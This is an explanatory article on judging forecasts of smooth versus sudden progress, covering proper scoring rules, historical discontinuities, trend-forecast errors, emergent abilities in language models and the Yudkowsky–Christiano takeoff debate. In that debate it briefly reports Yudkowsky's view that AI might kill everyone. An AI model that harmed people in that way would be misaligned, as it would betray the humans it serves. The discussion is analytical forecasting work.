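# Scoring forecasts of progress that is mostly smooth with occasional jumps

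## Why is it hard to say who was right about smooth or sudden progress?

People who forecast technology usually start from a trend. The price of solar panels, the number of transistors on a chip and the best score on many AI tests have each changed at a fairly steady rate for years at a stretch, so extending the past rate (a trend forecast) often works well. Occasionally a measure improves far more in one year than the earlier trend implied, which is called a jump or, by some researchers, a "discontinuity". On the gradualist view, measures that many people work to improve rarely jump, and jump less often as a field grows. On the jump view, large jumps are a normal part of progress, and their timing is hard to predict.

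It is hard to say who was right because both views expect most years to be uneventful. Suppose a measure has doubled every year for a decade. Forecaster A gives a 5% chance that it will jump next year, and forecaster B gives 20%. The measure doubles as usual, and both can truthfully say they expected that. If it had jumped, B could have cited it as evidence, but A could fairly have replied that things with a 5% chance do happen. The uneventful year is only slight evidence about which forecaster understands technology better, and it is hard to say how slight without some arithmetic.

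### The dispute over AI

The best-known dispute of this kind is about AI. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander traces it to 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated the economist Robin Hanson online. Hanson expected an AI revolution to unfold over decades, as the Industrial Revolution did. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers were building human-like AIs, the rest of the revolution would take between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, argued for gradual progress in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". In September 2021 he and Yudkowsky began debating the question on the chat platform Discord, and MIRI published the logs as the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*.

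"Takeoff" means the passage from AI that resembles other useful technology to AI that far outstrips people. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano expects a slow one, by which he means that world output will double over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. World output currently takes about 25 years to double, so his "slow" would still be far outside historical experience. His main reason is that a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to build, so if many people want the thing and the worse version is nearly as valuable, someone will build the worse version first. He also argues that a big laboratory can leap ahead in a field where only a few programmers have worked, but that where thousands of people and billions of dollars are already at work, somebody has usually made the easy improvements. He expected AI to be that crowded well before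 it transformed the world. By Alexander's account, he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

Yudkowsky mainly expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year and AI then to kill everyone, with no stretch of spectacular growth in between. In a nuclear pile, each neutron releases a certain number of further neutrons on average. A pile where that number is 0.999 is almost identical to one where it is 1.001, but the reaction dies away in the first and grows without limit in the second. He thought AI that improves AI would have much the same kind of threshold. He also pointed to humans, who share nearly all of their brain design with chimpanzees but have had vastly more effect on the planet. Finally, he argued that regulators and slow-moving companies would keep useful but imperfect AI out of most of the economy, so the early warning that Christiano hoped to see in the output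 figures might never appear.

He did not deny that some underlying quantity might improve smoothly. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper, and when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The rate of progress is the same in both years, but nobody knows at the time that effective IQ is the right thing to measure.

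Yudkowsky and Christiano each thought the world already looked the way he would expect if he were right. Yudkowsky summed up his story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply" and Christiano's as "things continue smoothly until their smooth growth ends the world smoothly". The two stories are nearly the same until the sharp end. Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, cars, aeroplanes and solar panels, which he thought had started out poor and improved gradually, and he complained that Yudkowsky was treating it like the atomic bomb. Yudkowsky replied that the Wright brothers' Flyer would be as good an example for his case as the bomb.

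Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed even about events that both had watched. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky regarded this as a break in trend that had caught gradualists off guard. Christiano answered with a 2014 graph showing that Go programs had gained about one "stone" of strength a year since 1980. He estimated that the first AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best programs of four years earlier, which is close to the trend. He conceded that a later version was far ahead of the trend, by perhaps ten years. Yudkowsky distrusted the use of stones as the unit, saying that someone who searches the past can usually find a measure on which the surprise disappears.

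Christiano tried to settle the question by offering to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky chose. He argued that if people who think like him are constantly surprised, Yudkowsky should be able to forecast something better than they can. Yudkowsky replied that he did not claim to know much about the years before the end, and that for most near-term questions he would extend the same trend lines as everybody else. (They did eventually agree on some forecasts, parts of which resolved in 2025 and 2026.) Christiano thought Yudkowsky's answer undercut any claim to a better record, and he seems to be right, because no outcome can favour one of two people who made the same forecast.

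### From opinions to scores

To make headway on such a dispute, forecasters need to give numbers. "A jump is unlikely" might mean 30% or 0.1%, and a person who says it can claim success almost whatever happens. A probability forecast assigns a number to each possible outcome of a well-defined question, and the numbers must add up to one. A forecaster who gives a jump a higher probability must therefore give a year without one a lower probability. A's 5% for a jump implies 1 − 0.05 = 95% for no jump, while B's 20% leaves only 80%.

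A scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a grade. The obvious rule, which penalises forecasters by the distance between their probability and the outcome (1 for a jump, 0 for no jump), can reward them for claiming more certainty than they have. Suppose B believes the chance of a jump is 20%. If B reports 20%, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If B instead claims that a jump is impossible, the expected penalty is only 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.20.

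Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution from which the outcome is drawn. The rule is strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Nobody knows the true distribution, but forecasters work out their expected score from what they believe, so the same property gives them a reason to report their beliefs honestly. Gneiting gives the example of a forecaster who works for a company and is penalized for each miss. The company wants the forecaster's best assessment, and can count on getting it only if that report has the lowest expected penalty. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), statisticians turned such rules into a principled method during the 1970s, with applications in meteorology, economics and psychology.

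The Brier score is the simplest proper rule for yes-or-no questions. It squares the distance, and lower is better. After a quiet year A scores 0.05² = 0.0025 and B scores 0.20² = 0.04. Squaring is enough to remove the reason to lie. If B believes 20% and says so, the expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Saying 5% makes it 0.1825, and saying zero makes it 0.20. In general, if the true probability is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

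(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term depends on the forecaster, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. The second is the penalty that even a perfect forecaster should expect. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, gives the same minimum expected penalty.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. With logarithms to base 2, A's score for the quiet year is log₂ 0.95 = −0.07 and B's is log₂ 0.80 = −0.32. This rule is also proper. If B believes the chance of a jump is 20%, B's expected score is −0.72 for forecasting 20% and −0.92 for forecasting 5%. The table gives all the scores in the example.

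| | No jump | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| A's Brier score (5% for a jump) | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| B's Brier score (20% for a jump) | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| A's log score | −0.07 | −4.32 |
| B's log score | −0.32 | −2.32 |

On a single yes-or-no question, the Brier and log scores always pick the same winner, since both favour whoever gave the higher probability to what happened. But they can differ greatly on the margin, especially when the probabilities are small. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly tied, at 0.980 and 0.998, while their log scores are −6.6 and −10.0. Someone who gave the event no chance at all gets a log score of minus infinity, which no later success can offset. Much of the argument over jumps is about whether rare events are merely rare or practically impossible, and the log score reflects that difference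 better. However, it also lets a single surprise outweigh everything else in a forecaster's record.

### How much one event can show

The log score is also convenient because the difference between two forecasters' scores measures the evidence for one over the other. The likelihood ratio is the probability that one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability that the other gave. For the quiet year it is 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19 in A's favour, and for a jump it would have been 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 in B's favour. An onlooker updates by multiplying their odds on the favoured forecaster by this ratio. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio is the evidence in bits, and each bit doubles the odds. The quiet year gives A log₂ 1.19 = 0.25 bits (the gap between −0.07 and −0.32 in the table), and a jump would have given B log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

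Both forecasters expected the quiet year, but A scores a quarter of a bit higher for it. An onlooker who began with even odds should now put 54% on A. If the year had brought a jump instead, the same onlooker should put 80% on B. Even a jump would not settle the matter for anyone with a firm opinion, since a person who had favoured A by nine to one would still favour A by nine to four.

Yudkowsky said that if spending on the effort to build human-level AI reached $10 trillion, Christiano's view would have predicted it perhaps 20 times as strongly as his own did. That would give Christiano's view an advantage of log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, more than twice the score B would get for the jump. Yudkowsky also recalled that expert forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee, and that he had not disagreed at the time, though he grew nervous as the match approached. If he would also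 have said 20%, the ratio between him and the forecasters is 0.20 / 0.20 = 1, so the win, however astonishing, was worth zero bits to either.

Christiano reasoned similarly in November 2021, when Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that had learned to play Atari games from unusually little practice. Christiano said that nobody could gain much on him by citing isolated events to which he would have given a probability of, say, 10%. To gain anything, a rival must have given such events a higher probability, which left less for the uneventful outcomes. A rival who gave an event 20% would gain log₂ (0.20 / 0.10) = 1 bit on Christiano if it happened, and would lose log₂ (0.90 / 0.80) = 0.17 bits each time it did not.

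A single score is also a poor guide to who is the better forecaster. If B is right that the chance of a jump is 20%, A will still get the better score in four years out of five. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, but one year's score can be far from the expected score.

Grading one forecaster alone is harder still, because the score depends heavily on the question. Someone who gives 50% to heads on a fair coin has made a perfect forecast, but their expected Brier score is 0.25. On a question where the true probability is 5%, a forecaster who carelessly says 20% has an expected score of 0.15² + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.07, which is far better. To judge whether 0.07 is good, we would need to know the best expected score anyone could have achieved, which depends on the true probability, *q*, that nobody observes.

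Comparing two people's forecasts on the same question avoids most of this problem. The term *q*(1 − *q*), which reflects the question's difficulty, is the same for both, so it cancels when the judge subtracts one expected score from the other. The difference shows whose forecast was closer to the truth. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) notes that if two forecasters both make the best use of what they know, and one has additional information, that one will have the better expected score under a strictly proper rule. A single result may still mislead.

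Christiano wanted to settle the dispute by comparing his forecasts with Yudkowsky's. He suspected that Yudkowsky would rather have him make predictions and grade them in absolute terms, and he objected that he had never claimed to meet an absolute standard, only to be more accurate than Yudkowsky. A comparison needs forecasts from both people, and by Christiano's account the attempts to bet kept stalling because Yudkowsky would not give probabilities for quantities at all. Yudkowsky did not see why he had to be the opponent. He thought that if Christiano named in advance some shares that would beat others, and they did, readers ought to be impressed whether or not Yudkowsky had bet against him. That is reasonable, but it is still a comparison, between Christiano's forecasts and the market's prices.

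## What counts as a jump, and how often have jumps happened?

A forecaster deciding whether to give a jump a 5% or a 20% chance can start with how often jumps have happened in the past. The best-known search for past jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, wanted to know whether AI was likely to jump ahead on the way to human-level ability. Its researchers looked for earlier jumps in the histories of ships, bridges, explosives, books and other technologies.

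### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. The researchers pick a measure, such as the length of the longest bridge span, and collect its record values and their dates. They decide what shape the trend has had (usually a straight line or an exponential curve) and how far back it goes, and they work out the average yearly progress over that period. For each new record, they then ask how long the old rate would have taken to get there, and subtract the time that actually passed:

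years gained = (new level − old level) / past yearly rate − years elapsed.

For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the levels. A jump of 10 to 100 years is "moderate" and a longer one is "large". Because of the subtraction, a measure that stays flat for a century and then catches up with its trend all at once does not count as a jump.

Superconductors, for example, carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists discovered the first one in 1911, and by 1986 the highest such temperature on record was 35 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the past rate of progress at 0.41 K a year. In 1987 a new ceramic reached 93 K. At the old rate, the extra 58 K would have taken 58 / 0.41 = 141 years. It took one year, so the jump was equal to 140 years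 of progress.

The answer depends heavily on the trend line. After 1986 the record rose by 5.7 K a year on average. At that rate, 58 K is about ten years of progress, and after subtracting the year that had elapsed, the same discovery is too small to count as even a moderate jump. Nobody in 1986 could have known the later rate, but AI Impacts reassesses the trend at every new data point, and this soon made a difference. When another material raised the record by 12 degrees to 105 K later in 1987, AI Impacts counted the gain as ten years of progress, rather than the 29 it would have been at the old rate.

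Some past trends are so short, sparse or noisy that a departure of ten years is not very surprising. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly broke with an established trend. AI Impacts (2019), which describes the method, calls the jumps that met this standard "robust".

Years are an intuitive unit, but a threshold set in years requires much larger improvements in fast-moving fields than in slow ones. A ten-year jump is a 7% improvement in a measure that doubles every century, and about a thousandfold improvement in one that doubles every year. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the computation used in the largest AI training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that pace, a sudden ten-thousandfold increase would be slightly under four years of progress, so AI Impacts would not count it. The group found no ten-year jump in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or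 in the error rate of AlexNet, the 2012 program that transformed image recognition. I would not read much into this, since a sudden improvement in a fast-moving field could be enormous and still fall short of ten years.

### What AI Impacts found

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years of progress, and fifteen had one of more than a hundred. The paper also describes the ten events that produced jumps that were both large and robust.

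| Event | What jumped | Size in years | Trends affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 | 3 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 | 2 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | 1 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | 1 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of passengers and of weapons | over 100 | 2 |
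| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | over 100 | 1 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 | 1 |
| First nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 | 1 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 | 1 |
| 1987 superconductor | Superconducting temperature | 140 | 1 |

AI Impacts' totals differ because some count events, some count jumps, and some count trends. It found 63 events. Ten were large and robust, five were moderate and robust, and the other 48 moved some trend by at least ten years without clearly breaking it. The "53 events" in its summary are the last two groups together. One event can make several measures jump, so the 63 events produced 88 jumps, and the ten large, robust events in the table produced 14. Those 14 jumps fell in 12 trends, because two trends jumped twice. AI Impacts says 32% of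 trends had a large, robust jump, which is 12 / 38. Grace's article mentions 37 trends at the start and 38 later on, and the percentages use 38.

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its 32% is not a base rate, meaning how often a kind of event has happened in a defined set of past cases. It gathered around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty on its website, and searching Google for pictures of abrupt graphs. It did not finish investigating about fifty of them. AI Impacts calls the result a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. But it followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps, so even that bound needs some care. A longer record is also more likely to contain a jump, so the share of trends with jumps means little without the number of years the records cover.

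The yearly rates are more useful, though the selection inflates them too. The average trend had large, robust jumps at a rate of about 0.1% a year. AI Impacts also gives a rate of 0.02% across all the years of all its measures. The two differ because the first averages the trends' rates, while the second pools their years. If one trend has one jump in 100 years and another has one in 900, the average of their rates is 0.56% a year, but pooling them gives two jumps in 1,000 years, or 0.2%. Pooling gives most of the weight to the longest records, and some of AI Impacts' records begin with thousands of years of poor data.

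At 0.1% a year, someone who followed ten independent trends for ten years would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one such jump. Yet large, robust jumps made up 14% of the progress in the average trend. They also tended to mark a lasting change of pace. By Grace's rough count, 15 of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. A forecaster who ignores jumps may therefore be badly wrong about the coming century, even if their forecasts for the next year are usually right.

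### A survey of 50 technologies

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate a base rate from technologies that nobody had chosen for their jumps. He took 50 from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read briefly about each, and judged whether its progress had been abrupt. He thought that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called the jumps in 12 of the 50 technologies (24%) "big". He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives four in 50, or very roughly 10%.

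Sempere counted the years from 1750, or from the technology's start if that was later, to its first big jump. The waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, so he put the chance of a big jump at about 1% a year for a technology that jumps at some point. Multiplying that by the 10% chance that a technology jumps at all gives 0.1% a year for any technology, the same as AI Impacts' rate.

The agreement between the two rates is weaker support than it looks. AI Impacts picked its trends because they seemed likely to have jumped, so its rate should be higher than Sempere's. It also tracked several trends over millennia, while Sempere started counting at the Industrial Revolution. Sempere's average covers only technologies that have already jumped, so it omits any that will jump after a longer wait. He acknowledged much of this, warning that someone interested in jumps may see too many of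 them and that the chance of a jump may vary from year to year.

A member of the AI Impacts team pointed out that the two projects had eight technologies in common. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three of those, all large and robust. That is a slightly higher share than the third he had assumed, though seven cases are too few to show much. The same person objected that the list mixes broad categories such as robotics with narrow ones such as condoms. A broad category contains many separate technologies, so it will probably have a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare.

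Another critic thought 24% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that a field has a big jump at some time, but little help in judging whether AI would jump just as it reached human level. The critic would have put the chance of that well below 5%, before allowing for the possibility that this reasoning was wrong, partly because so many people already work on AI. The critic also doubted several of Sempere's cases. Petroleum use may have shot up, but that happens whenever a better product replaces a worse one, and nobody had been trying to maximise it. The type of transistor that Sempere counted as a jump was at first slower and less reliable than its rival. Someone else added that computations per dollar grew at practically the same rate before and after that type of transistor was invented in 1959.

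One commenter raised the opposite objection: if a historian may search the archives for any variable that happened to rise smoothly, almost anything becomes "continuous", including the Industrial Revolution. The commenter suggested asking whether progress was sudden for the people it affected, and wondered how gradual the growth of European ships had looked to the Japanese or the Aztecs.

Most of these disagreements are hard to resolve because Sempere asked whether a *technology* had jumped, without specifying which quantity to measure. That let him include cases for which nobody has good data, but it also means two careful people can disagree about the same invention.

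### How far ordinary trend forecasts miss

Knowing how far off trend forecasts usually are makes it easier to recognise a jump. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues tested how accurately six formulas forecast the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources and computer hardware. One was a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles.

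Nagy and colleagues tested each formula by hindcasting. They fitted it to the data up to a past year, forecast the years that followed, and compared the forecasts with what had happened. They then repeated the test from other starting years. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law not far behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production also tends to grow exponentially. The square root of the error in the logarithm of cost grew linearly with the length of the forecast, typically by 2.5% a year, so the error itself grew faster and faster.

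Doyne Farmer and François Lafond explained in 2016 why errors grow this way. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, leaving 53. In their basic model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, whose standard deviation is *K*. The forecaster does not know the fixed amount, and estimates it by averaging the last *m* yearly changes. A forecast for τ years ahead then goes wrong for two reasons. The shocks of the coming τ years add up, which contributes a variance of τ*K*². The estimated rate is also slightly off, with a variance of *K*²/*m*, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year, which contributes τ²*K*²/*m*. The total is

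*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*).

For a forecast based on five past changes, the standard error is 1.1*K* after one year, 3.2*K* after five, 5.5*K* after ten and 10*K* after twenty. If *K* is 0.1, so that costs typically stray about 10% from trend in a year, a twenty-year forecast can easily be off by a factor of 2.7.

The forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same five changes, which makes big misses more common than they would be under a bell curve. Forecasts miss by more than three estimated standard errors about 4% of the time, compared with 0.3% under a bell curve. Someone who called every miss of that size a jump would report one in about one forecast in 25, even if no jumps ever happened.

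Farmer and Lafond found that good years tend to follow good years, and they widened the predicted errors to allow for this. After that adjustment, the hindcasting errors of very different technologies fell close to a single predicted distribution, which suggests that large breaks were infrequent in those series. This supports the gradualist view, at least for costs. But costs are among the things producers try hardest to improve, and the sample excluded technologies without a clear downward trend.

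### How the choice of measure makes or removes a jump

Suppose a quantity doubles every year. On a logarithmic scale it follows a straight line and never jumps. But suppose an analyst treats the trend as linear and averages past progress as AI Impacts does. After eleven doublings the quantity has gone from 1 to 2,048, an average gain of 186 a year. The next doubling adds another 2,048, which is eleven years of progress at that average rate. Because it happens in one year, the analyst counts it as a jump of ten years, and will find a jump every year from then on.

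Real cases can be just as sensitive to the shape of the trend. Using the usual straight lines and exponential curves, AI Impacts found eleven jumps in the tonnage of Royal Navy warships and six in their displacement (Grace counts eight). A hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date, fits both series better and leaves no jumps in either. Switching to a hyperbola also cuts the lead of the *Great Eastern*, an enormous Victorian steamship, over the previous trend from around 400 years to 11 or 13. But that hyperbola implied that ships would become infinitely large around the late 1860s, and apparently nobody built a bigger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. A curve that removes a past jump may therefore still have been the wrong one to forecast with.

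Sometimes two smooth trends combine to produce a jump. Ocean liners held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, and had been getting faster gradually. Aeroplanes had also been improving, from about 30 miles an hour in 1903, but they could not compete until they could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the ships. The missiles of 1957 overtook aeroplanes in much the same way. Grace notes that someone could have seen that jump coming by watching the speed of rockets, but not by watching only the record for crossing the ocean.

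Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a jump, and they were one in energy per weight. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly 0.5 to 2 times the energy of TNT by weight, and the first nuclear bombs had around 4,500 times. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* also compares the cost of explosive energy. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The same energy from a nuclear bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 counting only the cost of making another bomb, and $111,000 including the development programme. These estimates are rough and leave out the casings and other parts of conventional bombs, but they don't suggest that the atomic bomb made explosive energy cheaper at the time.

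One explanation is that people care more about cost than about weight. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smooth on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and there are plenty of small ones to find. AI Impacts' wider collection of measures gives this some support. AI Impacts sorted the measures by whether they tracked only a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, or something close to the purpose of the whole activity, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day.

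| Type of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 13 | 73 |
| Technical feature (for example, light intensity) | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Overall performance of a product | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 5 |

Features of products account for 73 of the 88 jumps. But several of those 16 trends overlap, including the three that jumped because of one pyramid, and six performance measures are a very small sample. Grace lists the effect of deliberate effort among the questions the project had not answered.

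When Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about particular AI results, Christiano said that the surprise of a jump should depend on how crowded the field was, how fast the measure had been improving, and how directly people were aiming at it. Yudkowsky replied that world-changing AI might come from an area that few people had worked on. If so, we could learn little about it from smooth progress on crowded measures. If the gradualist view covers only crowded measures, its supporters can also excuse any jump by saying afterwards that the field was not crowded enough, so they need to say beforehand which measures they mean.

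### Do language models suddenly gain new abilities?

The most thorough argument about measurement concerns large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted test scores against the amount of computation used in training and found dozens of cases where the score stayed near chance over a wide range and then rose sharply. For example, GPT-3 models could do almost no three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's makers had suspected a flaw in its design, but Google's PaLM, with a broadly similar design and about three times as many parameters, later did well.

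Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford answered that many of the leaps came from the way researchers scored the tests. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect answer is that probability to the tenth power. When accuracy per digit improves from 50% to 70%, the share of perfect answers rises from 0.1% to 3%, which still looks flat on a graph. When accuracy per digit improves by another 20 points, to 90%, the share rises from 3% to 35%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an even simpler case, in which a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of the model's size, but the test result shows only whether the score has passed a threshold, so it goes from 0 to 1 in a single step.

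Schaeffer and colleagues examined emergent abilities in one large collection of tests, and more than 92% of the abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing marking schemes. One required the whole answer to match exactly, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option above the others. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer also applied such harsh marking to image-recognition models, for which nobody had reported emergent abilities, and produced the same apparent leaps.

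Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks they also looked at the loss, which is essentially the log score with its sign reversed, and found that it improved even among small models whose test scores were near chance. But they did not think this explained everything. Some leaps occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to give credit for, and they could not tell from the loss at what model size a leap would come. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar point to Quanta Magazine, saying that the Stanford work doesn't show which measures will improve abruptly or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

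Later studies have found some jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), concluded that abilities appear once a model's training loss falls to a certain threshold, and that this threshold remains even with continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in a small model on several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary.

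I think the most interesting results come from training the same model repeatedly with different random starting values. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that the runs fell into clusters, with some models succeeding at a task and others failing. The clusters remained when the paper replaced exact matching with a continuous measure (the model's worst error on any single piece of the answer), which suggests that the scoring method did not cause them. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined the training process in ten runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared suddenly and at random times, when a model learned where in the text to look for the information the task required.

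These findings mean both sides can be right about the same data. Larger models succeed more often, so the average over many runs can rise smoothly even though each run leaps. The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and a leap during one training run does not necessarily produce a jump in the field's yearly record. The leaps also remain hard to forecast. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that attempts to extend the smooth laws for training loss to task scores have been considerably noisier and less reliable.

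For some uses, though, pass/fail scoring is a better measure than partial credit. An accountant needs the whole sum to be right, so to an accountant the leap from 3% to 35% is real, and the smooth improvement per digit was useful mainly as a warning that the leap was coming.

### What to fix in advance

Hindsight can make a surprise disappear, as Yudkowsky complained about AlphaGo, but it can also create one. If each of 20 independent measures has a 5% chance of jumping in a given year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will jump. Two people who want to test their views therefore have to agree on the terms before they see the results.

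Christiano proposed a simple test while trying to get Yudkowsky to bet, and credited the idea to Holden Karnofsky, who also took part in the conversations. They would choose ten quantities, and each forecaster would give probabilities for how many of them had a year with four times more change than any previous year. This one-sentence proposal is a good example of how much a short question leaves open.

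The two sides should first write down the measure they will use, including its scale. If a quantity has been doubling every year, "four times more change" could mean four times the largest previous absolute increase, which requires only a tripling, or four times the largest previous change in the logarithm, which requires a sixteenfold increase. The two sides should also write down how crowded they think each field is.

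Christiano's wording compares each year's change with the largest earlier one, so forecasters don't have to choose a trend line, such as a straight line or a hyperbola. However, one unusually large change early in the record can make it almost impossible for any later year to qualify. The length of the record also matters. If a series has ten past changes and the years are interchangeable, the next change has a one in eleven chance of being the largest so far, and a smaller chance of being four times the previous largest. With only two past changes, the chance of being the largest is one in three. The forecasters should therefore agree on where each record starts and how many future years the test covers, since a jump is more likely in five years than in one.

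On a perfectly steady trend, a year with four times the usual change is a three-year jump in AI Impacts' terms. Such jumps should happen much more often than the hundred-year jumps in the table, which makes them more useful for distinguishing the two views. With a threshold that almost nothing reaches, all ten quantities would show no jump under either view.

Finally, someone has to judge whether a jump happened. AI Impacts' researchers decided which jumps were robust after seeing the data, which is reasonable in a history but would be a poor way to settle a bet. A judge should have a named source for every number and a rule for what happens if the source revises its figures or stops publishing. The rule should also cover tests with maximum scores. Suppose the best score on an AI test is 70% and has never risen by more than 10 points in a year. A rise four times that large would take it to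 110%, so the test could never record a jump, however suddenly the models improved.

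## What does a batch of forecasts show that a single one cannot?

If forecaster A gives a jump a 5% chance in a given year and forecaster B gives it 20%, a year without a jump favors A by a quarter of a bit. This evidence adds up over many forecasts, and in 2021 Christiano suggested collecting them in batches of five. He wanted Yudkowsky to name cases where there was a 20% chance of something "crazy" happening, and Christiano would answer that the chance was more like 5%. If none of the five things happened, Christiano would get what he called a "bayes point", meaning a little evidence that his view was the better guide.

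### What five or twenty forecasts show

Christiano's numbers are the same as A's and B's. Suppose the five events are independent, so that learning one outcome doesn't help predict the others. The probability of all five outcomes is then the product of their separate probabilities, and the likelihood ratios multiply too. Five quiet outcomes favour A by (0.95 / 0.80)⁵ = 2.36, or 1.24 bits. One jump and four quiet outcomes favour B by (0.20 / 0.05) × (0.80 / 0.95)⁴ = 2.01.

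| Jumps out of five | Chance if A is right | Chance if B is right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 33% | 2.4 to 1 for A |
| 1 | 20% | 41% | 2.0 to 1 for B |
| 2 | 2% | 20% | 9.6 to 1 for B |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5% | 45 to 1 for B |

Five quiet outcomes are therefore only modest evidence for A, and should move an onlooker who began with even odds to 70% for A. The batch can also favour the wrong forecaster. There is a 23% chance of at least one jump if A is right, and a 33% chance of none if B is right.

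Christiano raised a harder case and left it open. Suppose he simply published his own forecasts, and 2 of 20 unlikely things then happened. He did not see how that would help him decide whether to pay more attention to Yudkowsky's views. On its own, it wouldn't help much. If he had said 5% each time, he would have expected one of the 20 to happen, and there was about a one in four chance of two or more. A rival who had said 20% would have expected four, with about a one in five chance of two or fewer. Neither of them has much to explain. But comparing the two forecasts does give an answer:

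(0.95 / 0.80)¹⁸ × (0.05 / 0.20)² = 1.38.

The odds move 1.38 to 1 towards the 5% forecaster, which is about half a bit. If one more of the quiet outcomes had been a jump, making three, the odds would have moved 3.4 to 1 towards the 20% forecaster instead. The 20% forecaster gains 2 bits on each jump and the 5% forecaster gains 0.248 bits on each quiet outcome, so they break even when jumps make up 0.248 / 2.248, or about 11%, of outcomes.

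This comparison only shows which of the two forecasts fits better, and both may be wrong. A forecast of 10% for each of the 20 events would have beaten A by 1.5 to 1 and B by 2.1 to 1.

Christiano also worked through a milder disagreement, in which he gave 4% and Yudkowsky gave 12% on each of eight bets. He estimated that he would gain a factor of 2 if all eight went his way, and that Yudkowsky would gain a factor of about 1.5 if one went Yudkowsky's way. The exact factors are 2.0 and 1.6.

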